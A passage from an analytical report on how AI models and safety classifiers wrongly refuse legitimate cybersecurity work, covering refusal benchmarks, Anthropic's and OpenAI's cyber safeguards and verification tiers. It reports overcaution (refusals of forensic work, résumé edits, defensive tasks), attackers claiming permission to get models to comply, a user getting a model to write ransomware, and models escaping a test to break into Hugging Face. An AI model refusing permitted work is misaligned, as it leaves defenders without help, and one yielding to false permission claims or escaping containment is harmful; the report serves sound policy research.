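For seven of the eight models, this is the opposite of the desired result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every case wrong in both columns. Differences in how the tasks were worded may explain part of the reversal. Jones and colleagues also point to the agents' reliance on the web address. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused work on the practice servers, saying that the address belonged to a real production website. Gemini 3.1 Pro made few false refusals, but the researchers attribute this to a general reluctance to refuse offensive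 work rather than a better understanding of where it was.

Agents examined the target and then refused in only 18 of the 800 runs on real sites. In a third test, where agents only had to survey real websites and plan an assessment without attacking anything, six of the eight models never refused. When the researchers asked the models what kind of site they had examined, most models usually recognised real sites, so better perception alone would not have changed their decisions.

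An agent could in principle avoid the false refusals on practice servers by examining a server's security certificate and the content of its pages to determine whether the site is real. It still could not determine from these whether the site's owner had agreed to a test, and Jones and colleagues accept that agents cannot reliably verify this. Their rule for red targets avoids the need to verify permission by having agents refuse everyone. A tester hired by a hospital would then face a false-refusal rate of 100% for that job, much like the researcher who needs a working ransomware builder. The framework does not yet specify what an agent should do with yellow targets, where Jones and colleagues place most security work.

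### What AI companies report

On 1 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had refused 91.5% of the requests it should have refused in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure recall. Fortune also warned that Astra might refuse legitimate work, such as a request to find and patch a vulnerability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), published the same day, reports that OpenAI expected its limits on the model to prevent some legitimate defensive work.

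OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model, says that Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. The false-refusal rate can therefore vary by user. Penetration testers are more likely than most customers to send requests that look risky, and those flagged for that reason would face a higher rate than the average user.

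Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that, in cyber tests with the coding agent Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The company's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its general usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, but those low rates evidently do not carry over to security.

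Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1, a more recent model, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable, and it expects to keep blocking some benign uses. A tester can use this comparison to rank the models, but not to estimate how likely any of them is to block a day's work.

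According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two figures are compatible because the index covers economically useful tasks and includes little security work, which also makes the 8% figure a poor guide for someone who needs Fable 5 for security.

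During a break-in at Hugging Face, a cloud model refused to do forensic work, and according to Cisco Talos, the refusal delayed the company's response. Individual cases like this can show the harm a refusal does, but not how often models refuse legitimate security work.

### Who decided that a request was legitimate?

Every false-refusal rate depends on someone's judgement that the model should have answered. The students' requests have the strongest claim to legitimacy, because the competition's organisers had authorised the students to defend those systems. But that authorisation covers only the event, and the researchers treated every request as legitimate because of where it came from. The program for trying default passwords was meant for training people for a competition try-out, not for defending a network under attack, so the authorisation doesn't establish that the request was legitimate,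 though it may have been.

The borderline prompts in CyberSecEval 2 have no real user or network behind them, so nobody could have authorised them, and their legitimacy rests on the opinion of the people who assembled them. XSCode's prompts rest on the opinions of six graduate students, who spent 24 hours in total choosing 589 from more than 3,000 candidates, or less than half a minute per candidate. That may be enough time to judge a request for ordinary code, but it would not be enough to judge a request for a password dumper.

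Other researchers could check such opinions by having several people label the same prompts independently and reporting how much they agree. Young and Moody found no standard measure of agreement on refusal labels in the thirteen collections they reviewed. *Same Request, Different Boundary* is stricter because its three experts had to agree on every request. Linder and colleagues suggest judging a request by how often legitimate users can be expected to make it, which depends less on opinion.

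Jones and colleagues could be certain about their practice servers because they had built them. Refusing to attack the real websites was correct only because their own rule forbids attacks on such targets, no matter who asks. A hospital that wanted its staff to use an agent for testing would count some of those refusals as errors.

The competition requests were known to be authorised, so the competition figure is better evidence of how often models refuse real defenders. Not all 291 refusals were avoidable, however, because the models saw only the text, and an attacker could have sent some of the same requests. The borderline prompts were written to show no malicious intent, so a careful reader should be able to recognise most of them as benign. Qwen3-32B failed on 22.5% of those prompts, and most of these failures were clearly the model's mistakes. The 12.2% from the competition includes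 both such mistakes and refusals that better reading could not have prevented, in unknown proportions.

Researchers could begin to separate the two by mixing the 291 refused requests with requests that investigators had recovered from criminals' accounts. They could then ask experienced penetration testers to pick out the students' requests without telling them where any request came from. If the testers could do this reliably, a better model could answer the students' requests without helping more criminals. Where the testers could not tell the requests apart, the students would have needed some way to prove who they were.

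## By what rules do AI companies block cyber requests, and at what cost?

If students made the same requests to one of the newest models, a separate classifier might block them even if the model itself did not refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both run cyber classifiers and publish rules about which kinds of security work the classifiers block. Some of the resulting false positives are deliberate, because the companies knowingly block categories that include legitimate work unless they have vetted the user.

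### Anthropic's two categories

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sets out the rules for two of the company's model families. "Prohibited use" covers work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. "High-risk dual use" covers work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive tools.

Anthropic blocks both prohibited and dual-use cyber requests by default. Customers can apply for verification, which can lift the block on dual-use work but not on prohibited use. Without it, a penetration tester who asks for an exploit is blocked, as is someone who asks for ransomware. The password skill's script would probably count as offensive tooling, so it would be blocked for an unverified tester as well as for a thief.

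The rules differ somewhat between models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 may flag exploit generation, penetration testing and searches for vulnerabilities in binaries (compiled programs). Users can still scan source code for vulnerabilities. One possible reason is that a company usually has the source code of its own software, while an attacker may have only the binary. The file type would then be weak and often misleading evidence of ownership, since anyone can download open-source code and a hospital usually has only the binaries of the software it buys.

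Fable, a more capable family, has stricter classifiers that target exploits, malware and attack tools. But in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic also warns users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect "high fallback rates" on routine security tasks. In a *fallback*, a less capable model answers instead.

### Classifiers, refusals and what the user sees

When the main model refuses a request because of its training, the user can ask why and rephrase the request. A cyber classifier is separate from the main model, so the company can change the classifier's threshold, or switch it off for some customers, without retraining the main model.

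OpenAI combines the two for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that first checks only whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a second model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor Astra's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while writing. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output and runs another check to decide whether to continue.

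An example in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) helps separate the effects of a model's training from those of system-level safeguards. OpenAI asked several models for a Mac program that bypasses prompts from Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, both by default and under Daybreak Blue, an access tier for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards, so the second refusal must have come from the model's training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, wrote the program.

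When a request triggers Fable's cyber classifier, the user usually still gets an answer. By default, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. The rest of the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back to Fable, where the original message may trigger the classifier again. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses until they edit the message or choose another model.

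Developers who call Fable from their own software get an automatic switch only if they set one up. Without it, their program receives a normal response code and a reason for stopping, but no answer. A security product that doesn't check for this could stall in the middle of an investigation.

Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. This is a particular problem for defenders, because evidence of an attack often includes material from the attack itself. For example, someone who asks what happened on a server may have to attach the intruder's commands.

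OpenAI also responds to patterns in a user's behaviour, which can include repeated attempts to link exploits together. It may monitor the account more closely, set stricter limits, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

### How much work the rules block

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the generally available version of Astra can review code for flaws and patch them, but it refuses requests such as writing a *proof-of-concept exploit*, which is code that shows an attacker could use a flaw.

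OpenAI measured how often its models complete security tasks with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue. The first two rows below come from tests of whether the safeguards allow useful defensive work. The third covers requests for more advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights.

| Task | Sol, ordinary access | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
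|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% |

Astra can write most of these exploits, so the safeguards explain why it completed only 2.4% of them with ordinary access. If the tasks it completed with ordinary access were among those it completed with Daybreak Blue, the safeguards stopped about 97% of the exploit tasks it could do. OpenAI treats these as defensive tasks, so by its own classification nearly all of those blocks are false positives. The safeguards would block a smaller share of a penetration tester's daily work, much of which consists of tasks such as reading code. But OpenAI reports that Daybreak Blue also raised completion of vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching to 100%, so the ordinary safeguards evidently interfere with some of that work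 too.

Sol's results suggest that different layers block different requests. Removing the system-level safeguards raised its completion of exploit tasks from 5% to 90%, so those safeguards had been blocking most of them. Removing them made almost no difference on the advanced requests, which means trained refusals were blocking those. OpenAI can remove the safeguards for an approved customer by changing a setting, but reducing the refusals takes a differently trained model. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the advanced requests, and approved researchers can now apply for the newer model introduced in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

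Anthropic has published less. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that when the company released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. That figure covers all users and all the classifiers, including those for biology. If security work made up 2% of sessions, all of them could have fallen back and the figure would still be correct.

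To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, but only in the categories where it finds the fewest false positives. As of September 2026, these were biology, the development of advanced language models, and *distillation* (copying a model by training another on its outputs). Cybersecurity is the only other category that Fable's classifiers cover, so it presumably has the highest false-positive rate of the four.

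### Irregular's alternative

Linder, Segal and their colleagues at the security company Irregular proposed a different kind of rule in February 2026. They would ignore the user's stated purpose and rate the technical content of a request on five properties. The last column below shows how their experts rated the earlier request to copy password files from a company's cloud storage and erase the logs.

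| Property | What it measures | Scale | Cloud-storage request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to nearly all | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Likely harm if the user is malicious | Negligible to catastrophic | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Expertise the answer would show | Non-expert to expert with 10 or more years' experience | Low to moderate |
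| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential | Limited |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users would ask | Extremely rare to extremely common | Low |

A company then chooses a policy based on the ratings. The strictest example in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The cloud-storage request has medium risk, so it fails whatever preamble the user writes. A policy like this would prevent the reversal that Linder and colleagues found when they changed the preamble.

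The ratings also allow finer distinctions than a topic ban. A request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes little to an attack. A request that also asks for exploits for any flaws found contributes meaningfully, and one that then has the model search the internet for vulnerable targets and attack them contributes almost everything. The main distinction in OpenAI's rules for Astra is between finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them.

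Two requests can involve the same technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue but differ in risk. For example, one asks how to make a script run whenever a user logs in to Windows, and another asks how to make software load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky, less complex and much more common among legitimate users.

But they also rate its defensive benefit as negligible, so the strictest policy would refuse it even though administrators often need to do this. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit the same request with "meaningful defensive relevance", which seems inconsistent with that rating. Irregular accepts in *Same Request, Different Outcome* that a highly restrictive policy would probably block many useful defensive requests.

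Experts can disagree about the other ratings too. Irregular's annotators could not agree on whether extracting data from NTDS.dit, the file where a Windows network stores its users' password hashes, takes an apprentice's skill or a practitioner's. They found expected frequency particularly subjective, because each expert judged it from their own work experience. Linder and colleagues recommend using data on real requests instead, but someone would still have to decide which requests are similar enough to count together. The framework also has no automatic method for assigning the ratings. Because it treats each request separately, an attacker can still split a job into harmless-looking parts.

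The framework doesn't measure how often malicious users make a request. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this, since the ratio of malicious to legitimate use may matter more than legitimate use alone. The framework could reduce avoidable errors and make the remaining errors consistent, but it can't lower the false-positive floor, because the password script would get the same ratings whoever asked for it.

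### What defenders report

Evidence from outside the AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Campbell and colleagues measured refusals of real defenders' requests, but only in models from 2024. Accounts from 2026 are better evidence of where the newer safeguards cause trouble than of how often they do.

Complaints began as soon as Anthropic released Fable 5. On 10 June, TechCrunch published Franceschi-Bicchierai's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Users also filed public bug reports. In one, listed in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a user complained that Fable refused to help edit an application security architect's résumé. If the report is accurate, the error was plainly avoidable, because editing a résumé does not help an attacker.

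TechCrunch covered the subject again in July, reporting complaints from offensive researchers. According to a summary in OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the limits were hindering both these researchers and people who defend networks. Anthropic also faced the opposite complaint. In June the US government had imposed export controls on its Fable and Mythos models, partly because of a report that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could have addressed either complaint more easily if it had let the other get worse.

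The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test. Hugging Face's engineers had 17,600 intrusion logs to examine and asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the attackers' commands and exploits. The models largely refused, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The engineers wrote that the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". They moved the work to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

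Hugging Face's business includes hosting such models, so it could switch quickly. Bianco (2026) points out in *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco Talos in August, that most security teams could not. He argues that every refusal during an attack delays defenders, while attackers use models that don't refuse. He recommends that organisations record how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready. Pooled records from several organisations could replace much of the anecdotal evidence with a measured refusal rate.

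In a small experiment, the security company ExtraHop asked AI agents to investigate the exploitation of a Windows flaw. Many models refused when the request named the flaw, but most completed the job when it instead described suspicious behaviour, such as a server making connections it had no reason to make. One major model refused every version. Most of these refusals were apparently avoidable, since the purpose of the investigation had not changed. However, the second wording may have been safer, because it no longer asked about a particular vulnerability.

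TechTarget reports that vendors are building products that can switch between models, including open-weight ones they host themselves. Fifteen of them formed the Agentic SOC Alliance in July and proposed a common design. Refusals are only part of the reason, since no single model found more than 40% of vulnerabilities in tests by Palo Alto Networks. The vendors quoted sell these products, and there is no count of how many defenders have moved to open-weight models.

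CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from October, proposes that when a safeguard interrupts a model examining code, defenders treat the interruption as a hint that something in the code needs attention. Researchers could test how reliable the hint is by submitting vulnerable code and its patched version and comparing the block rates. But if the method works, attackers could also use it by submitting open-source code and looking closely at whatever triggers a block.

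### The companies' case

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to accept many false positives. OpenAI classes Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, its highest level of concern. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and linked them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, and plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions later.

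Britain's AI Security Institute tested what such a model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, never succeeded. The attack was easier than usual because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but few companies would want anyone to be able to attempt it for $168.

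On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used existing methods, and the NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

A company that distrusts its safeguards can also withhold the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. For defenders without special access, the alternative to a model that blocks too much may therefore be no model at all. The decision also suggests that stricter thresholds alone are not enough, because a filter that blocks more legitimate work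 can still miss an attacker who has learned to get around it.

OpenAI's tests give some evidence that Astra's safeguards are hard to get around. OpenAI found new *jailbreaks* (prompts that defeat the safeguards) that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. These results cover only the methods and time available to the testers, and a criminal group that finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

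### Does blocking defenders reduce attacks?

A block prevents an attack only if the attacker has no equally good alternative. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* argues that blanket refusals reliably obstruct defenders but stop few determined attackers, who use open-weight models or remove a model's refusals. It relies heavily on the break-in at Hugging Face, where the attackers never used a commercial service with safeguards. That case is poor evidence about criminals, because the attackers were OpenAI's own models, running in a test with their safeguards removed.

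Suppose a group of requests contains 33 legitimate ones for each malicious one, as in the overlap of the hypothetical marketplace. Blocking them all is worthwhile if stopping one attacker prevents more harm than 33 refusals cause. If four out of five attackers switch to another model and do just as well, the company refuses 165 legitimate requests for each attack it prevents, so each prevented attack would have to be five times as harmful to justify the block.

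Blocking the password script probably does more harm than good, because Mimikatz has been free to download for years and a thief who gets a refusal loses little. The case for blocking is stronger when a model can take over a hardened network for $168, because the potential harm is large and an attacker may have no equally good substitute. The argument therefore depends on the gap between the restricted model and the best unrestricted one. Bianco believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but he offers no measurement. The AI Security Institute's result shows that one generation of models can make a large difference on a difficult attack, so models with similar general reasoning may still differ in their ability to carry out attacks.

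Running open-weight models on the same simulated network would directly test whether blocking Astra denies attackers anything. If they failed where Astra succeeded, the block would deny attackers that capability until open models caught up. Anthropic proposes a similar comparison for judging jailbreaks. According to the security training organisation SANS, Anthropic's first criterion is how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, and the company concluded that the jailbreak reported before Fable's withdrawal had exposed no cyber capabilities unique to its Mythos models.

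Attackers' choice of models would also be informative. The NCSC found attackers using both cheap open models and illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The use of open models supports the critics, since no company's classifier can screen those requests. But people who pay for illicit access presumably think the commercial models are worth the money, so restrictions on those models probably hinder them. Investigators could record which model each attacker used, what it contributed, and whether the attacker had first tried one that refused. Comparing the number of attacks before and after a rule changed would provide much weaker evidence, because many other things affect that number.

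AI companies could run a controlled trial to learn how many of the requests they block are legitimate. They could relax one dual-use rule for a random sample of ordinary accounts, keep full monitoring in place, and have investigators review what those users did with the answers. This would carry some risk, so it would suit vulnerability scanning or password utilities better than exploits for hardened systems. Following the accounts that remained restricted would be harder, because the company can't see what an attacker does after switching to an open-weight model.

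## Can a stated purpose or a verified identity stand in for intent?

Believing users who say they have permission to test a system would be the simplest way for an AI company to spare penetration testers from its cyber blocks, but it would also let through attackers who say the same thing. An identity check is harder to pass and can lower the false-positive floor considerably, but it doesn't establish whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test.

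### Attackers also claim permission

The attackers in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). They targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025.

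Such claims seem to be common. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of prompt logs and other files that attackers had accidentally exposed online. Attackers often claimed that they had permission or owned the system, and the models often complied. The researchers found no sophisticated tricks for getting past the models' safeguards. Talos did not count how often these claims worked, and it could study only attackers careless enough to expose their logs.

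This seems to conflict with the study of student defenders, in which claiming authorisation did not make models more willing to help. But the students asked older models single questions, and an attacker can keep trying until a model agrees. A model can therefore refuse an honest tester who asks once and still help an attacker who persists.

Even a complete record of the conversations may not show whether the work was authorised. Talos examined 64 sessions in which a Brazilian operator tested shopping, healthcare and other sites. The operator kept test spreadsheets and had a report in a security company's name, which suggested paid consultancy, but other evidence suggested that some of the testing was unauthorised. Nick Biasini of Talos says in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do such work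 for a living.

A claim of permission is useful evidence only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. In the overlap of the hypothetical marketplace, there are about 33 legitimate cases for each malicious one. If 80% of testers claim permission and only 40% of attackers do, the ratio among those who claim it rises to about 66 to one. But attackers can easily make the same claim, and they have a reason to if a model is more likely to help people who claim permission. Once 80% of attackers do so, the ratio is back to 33 to one.

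An admission of bad intent is much better evidence, because honest users have little reason to make one. But a screen that relies on admissions will catch only attackers who are careless or very frank.

Some models in Talos's logs required a written scope or a link to a bug bounty programme before continuing. This evidence is harder to fake than a sentence claiming permission, but a model can't phone the client named in a document to check it. The consultancy Convective's response to the Talos study, *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, recommends checking permission in a separate system that the conversation can't influence. AI companies have started by checking the user's identity, which is easier.

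### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone who wants to fix them or to exploit them. Verified users would have fewer interruptions, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

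In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work, for its most thoroughly vetted customers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI was also expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It warned that it might limit access where it could see little of how people used the model, such as on other companies' platforms.

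GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access on similar tasks. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. With Trusted Access, it wrote the exploit and a practice server to test it on, but declined to use the exploit against a named live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on the live system, although the published result comes from a local test server.

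That last request didn't show that the live system's owner had agreed. OpenAI had vetted the user, and the model treated that as enough. Vetting addresses only the user's identity, but OpenAI writes in the same post that it needs to be surer of the target and the permission for the work, as well as the user's identity, before it can responsibly widen access.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. In August, OpenAI split access into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and attack testing. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused many requests from approved users. It completed 57.3% of OpenAI's advanced requests, far fewer than its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

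OpenAI has since made Blue less useful for its newest models. The table shows the safeguards that apply when an approved customer switches on Daybreak.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Fewer refusals |
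| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can't apply for Red, though OpenAI says some may have it as an exception. An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone with no approval. Blue also no longer gives that researcher the high completion rates OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra, unless they work in an organisation with Red.

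OpenAI reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use Daybreak. These figures don't measure how many legitimate testers the programme still leaves out.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026. It now has three tiers, which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
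|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, adversary emulation, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
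| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

To get Defense Access, individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details, and all applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. An established testing firm can qualify with one item, such as an accreditation or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two testers with attack-testing certificates. It must also have public information about its services and provide a recent client reference, a redacted contract or a redacted report.

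A company's own red team must show that the company runs a serious security programme and that the team has relevant skills or experience. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation.

Approved organisations must also protect their accounts. Defense Access requires *multi-factor authentication* (a second proof of identity besides the password). Organisations in this tier must also replace their API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier and require a login method that resists phishing. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access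 adds single sign-on and managed devices with protection against malware.

Anthropic keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse, unless an organisation already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent.

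Approval covers only an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty work. A firm that tests clients' networks, as most penetration testers do, needs a second approval, which Anthropic aims to give in about a week. Clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. So a tester who wanted help with the password script for a client's laptop would probably need an employer with both Red Team Access and approval for client work.

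Approved users still run into false positives. Anthropic warns them to expect some refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows, and OpenAI gives a similar warning even for Red. Some of these errors may be avoidable, since both companies know who the user is and have decided to permit the work.

### How a verified group changes the threshold

Verification can lower the false-positive floor because it adds information that the request lacks. Suppose each case in the hypothetical marketplace's overlap is a request from a different user, giving 4,975 legitimate users and 150 attackers. Suppose a verification programme admits 80% of the legitimate users and 2% of the attackers.

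| Group in the overlap | Legitimate users | Attackers | Legitimate users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,975 | 150 | 33 |
| Verified | 3,980 | 3 | 1,327 |
| Unverified | 995 | 147 | 7 |

Suppose letting one attacker through does as much harm as 100 wrongful refusals. A company without verification should then block everyone in the overlap, because doing so causes only 33 wrongful refusals for each attacker stopped. A company with verification should block only the unverified users, because blocking the verified ones too would cause 1,327 more wrongful refusals for each additional attacker stopped. Verification therefore reduces wrongful refusals from 4,975 to 995 but lets three attackers through. With each of those attackers counted as 100 wrongful refusals, the total harm falls from 4,975 to 1,295.

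The company still catches 497 of the marketplace's 500 malicious cases, including all 350 outside the overlap, for a recall of 99.4%. Its false-positive rate is 1.0%. Without verification, the formula gives a false-positive floor of 5% × (0.994 − 0.7)/0.3, or 4.9%, at the same recall.

The company can use the same reasoning to set a classifier's threshold when some requests in the overlap look worse than others. It should block a verified user's request only if attackers are at least 13 times as likely as legitimate users to send it (1,327 divided by 100). It should block an unverified user's request unless legitimate users are about 15 times as likely as attackers to send it.

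This is bad for honest users who remain unverified, perhaps only because they lack a certificate or don't want to send a stranger their passport. Attackers make up 2.9% of the whole overlap but 12.9% of its unverified users, so a company has more reason to be strict with unverified users than it did before verification existed.

Verification also stops helping if too many attackers pass the check. In this example, the company should let the verified group through only if it contains fewer than 40 attackers, about a quarter of the 150. If each attack did as much harm as 2,000 refusals, even three attackers would be too many. A company therefore needs stricter checks for more dangerous capabilities, which may be why OpenAI reserves looser safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Red customers.

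The share of attackers who pass is unlikely to stay at 2%, because a verified account becomes more valuable to them as it unlocks more. Companies could estimate the real share by investigating a random sample of verified accounts. Counting only banned accounts would miss attackers who avoided detection.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest professionals

A verified account remains verified after somebody steals it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that thieves can sell stolen API keys or use them to run attacks that are billed and attributed to the owner. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations.

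The seven-day limit on keys would have interrupted that second operation, unless the thieves could steal each replacement. Some thieves can, because malware on the owner's computer may keep sending them new credentials. Phishing-resistant logins and device controls help with different parts of the problem, but they make the programme harder for a small firm to join.

Attackers can also try to pass identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used automation to defeat them when opening accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The same criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the eight months it reviewed, but it could count only misuse it had detected.

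Vetting by a government agency can fail as well. Fortune (2022) reported that a hacker had apparently posed as the head of a financial company to join InfraGard, through which the FBI shares security information with businesses. The hacker then offered to sell a database of InfraGard's more than 80,000 members. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its own checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

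One tester's experience suggests that Anthropic's early checks were weak. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how Claude Code blocked him when he asked about new configuration options in Git. Anthropic approved him within days but told him he still couldn't write ransomware. He then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write some. This is a single case from April, six months before Anthropic introduced the three tiers, so it is poor evidence about the current checks.

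Helton compares the programme to "know your customer" rules, under which banks verify customers' identities, learn what activity is normal for them and examine high-risk customers more closely. Verifying identity can help even when it doesn't reveal intent, because a user whose name is on file risks being caught, which may deter some misuse. But banks can follow suspicious money through their own accounts, while an AI company may not know what happens to an exploit after the user copies it.

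A real professional can also be dishonest. One of the ShinyHunters-linked attackers claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Anthropic also describes an espionage group that included two computer science students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations. Credentials are good evidence of skill, but attackers need skill too. Background checks can find a criminal record, but they can't predict a first offence.

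### Legitimate users who cannot qualify

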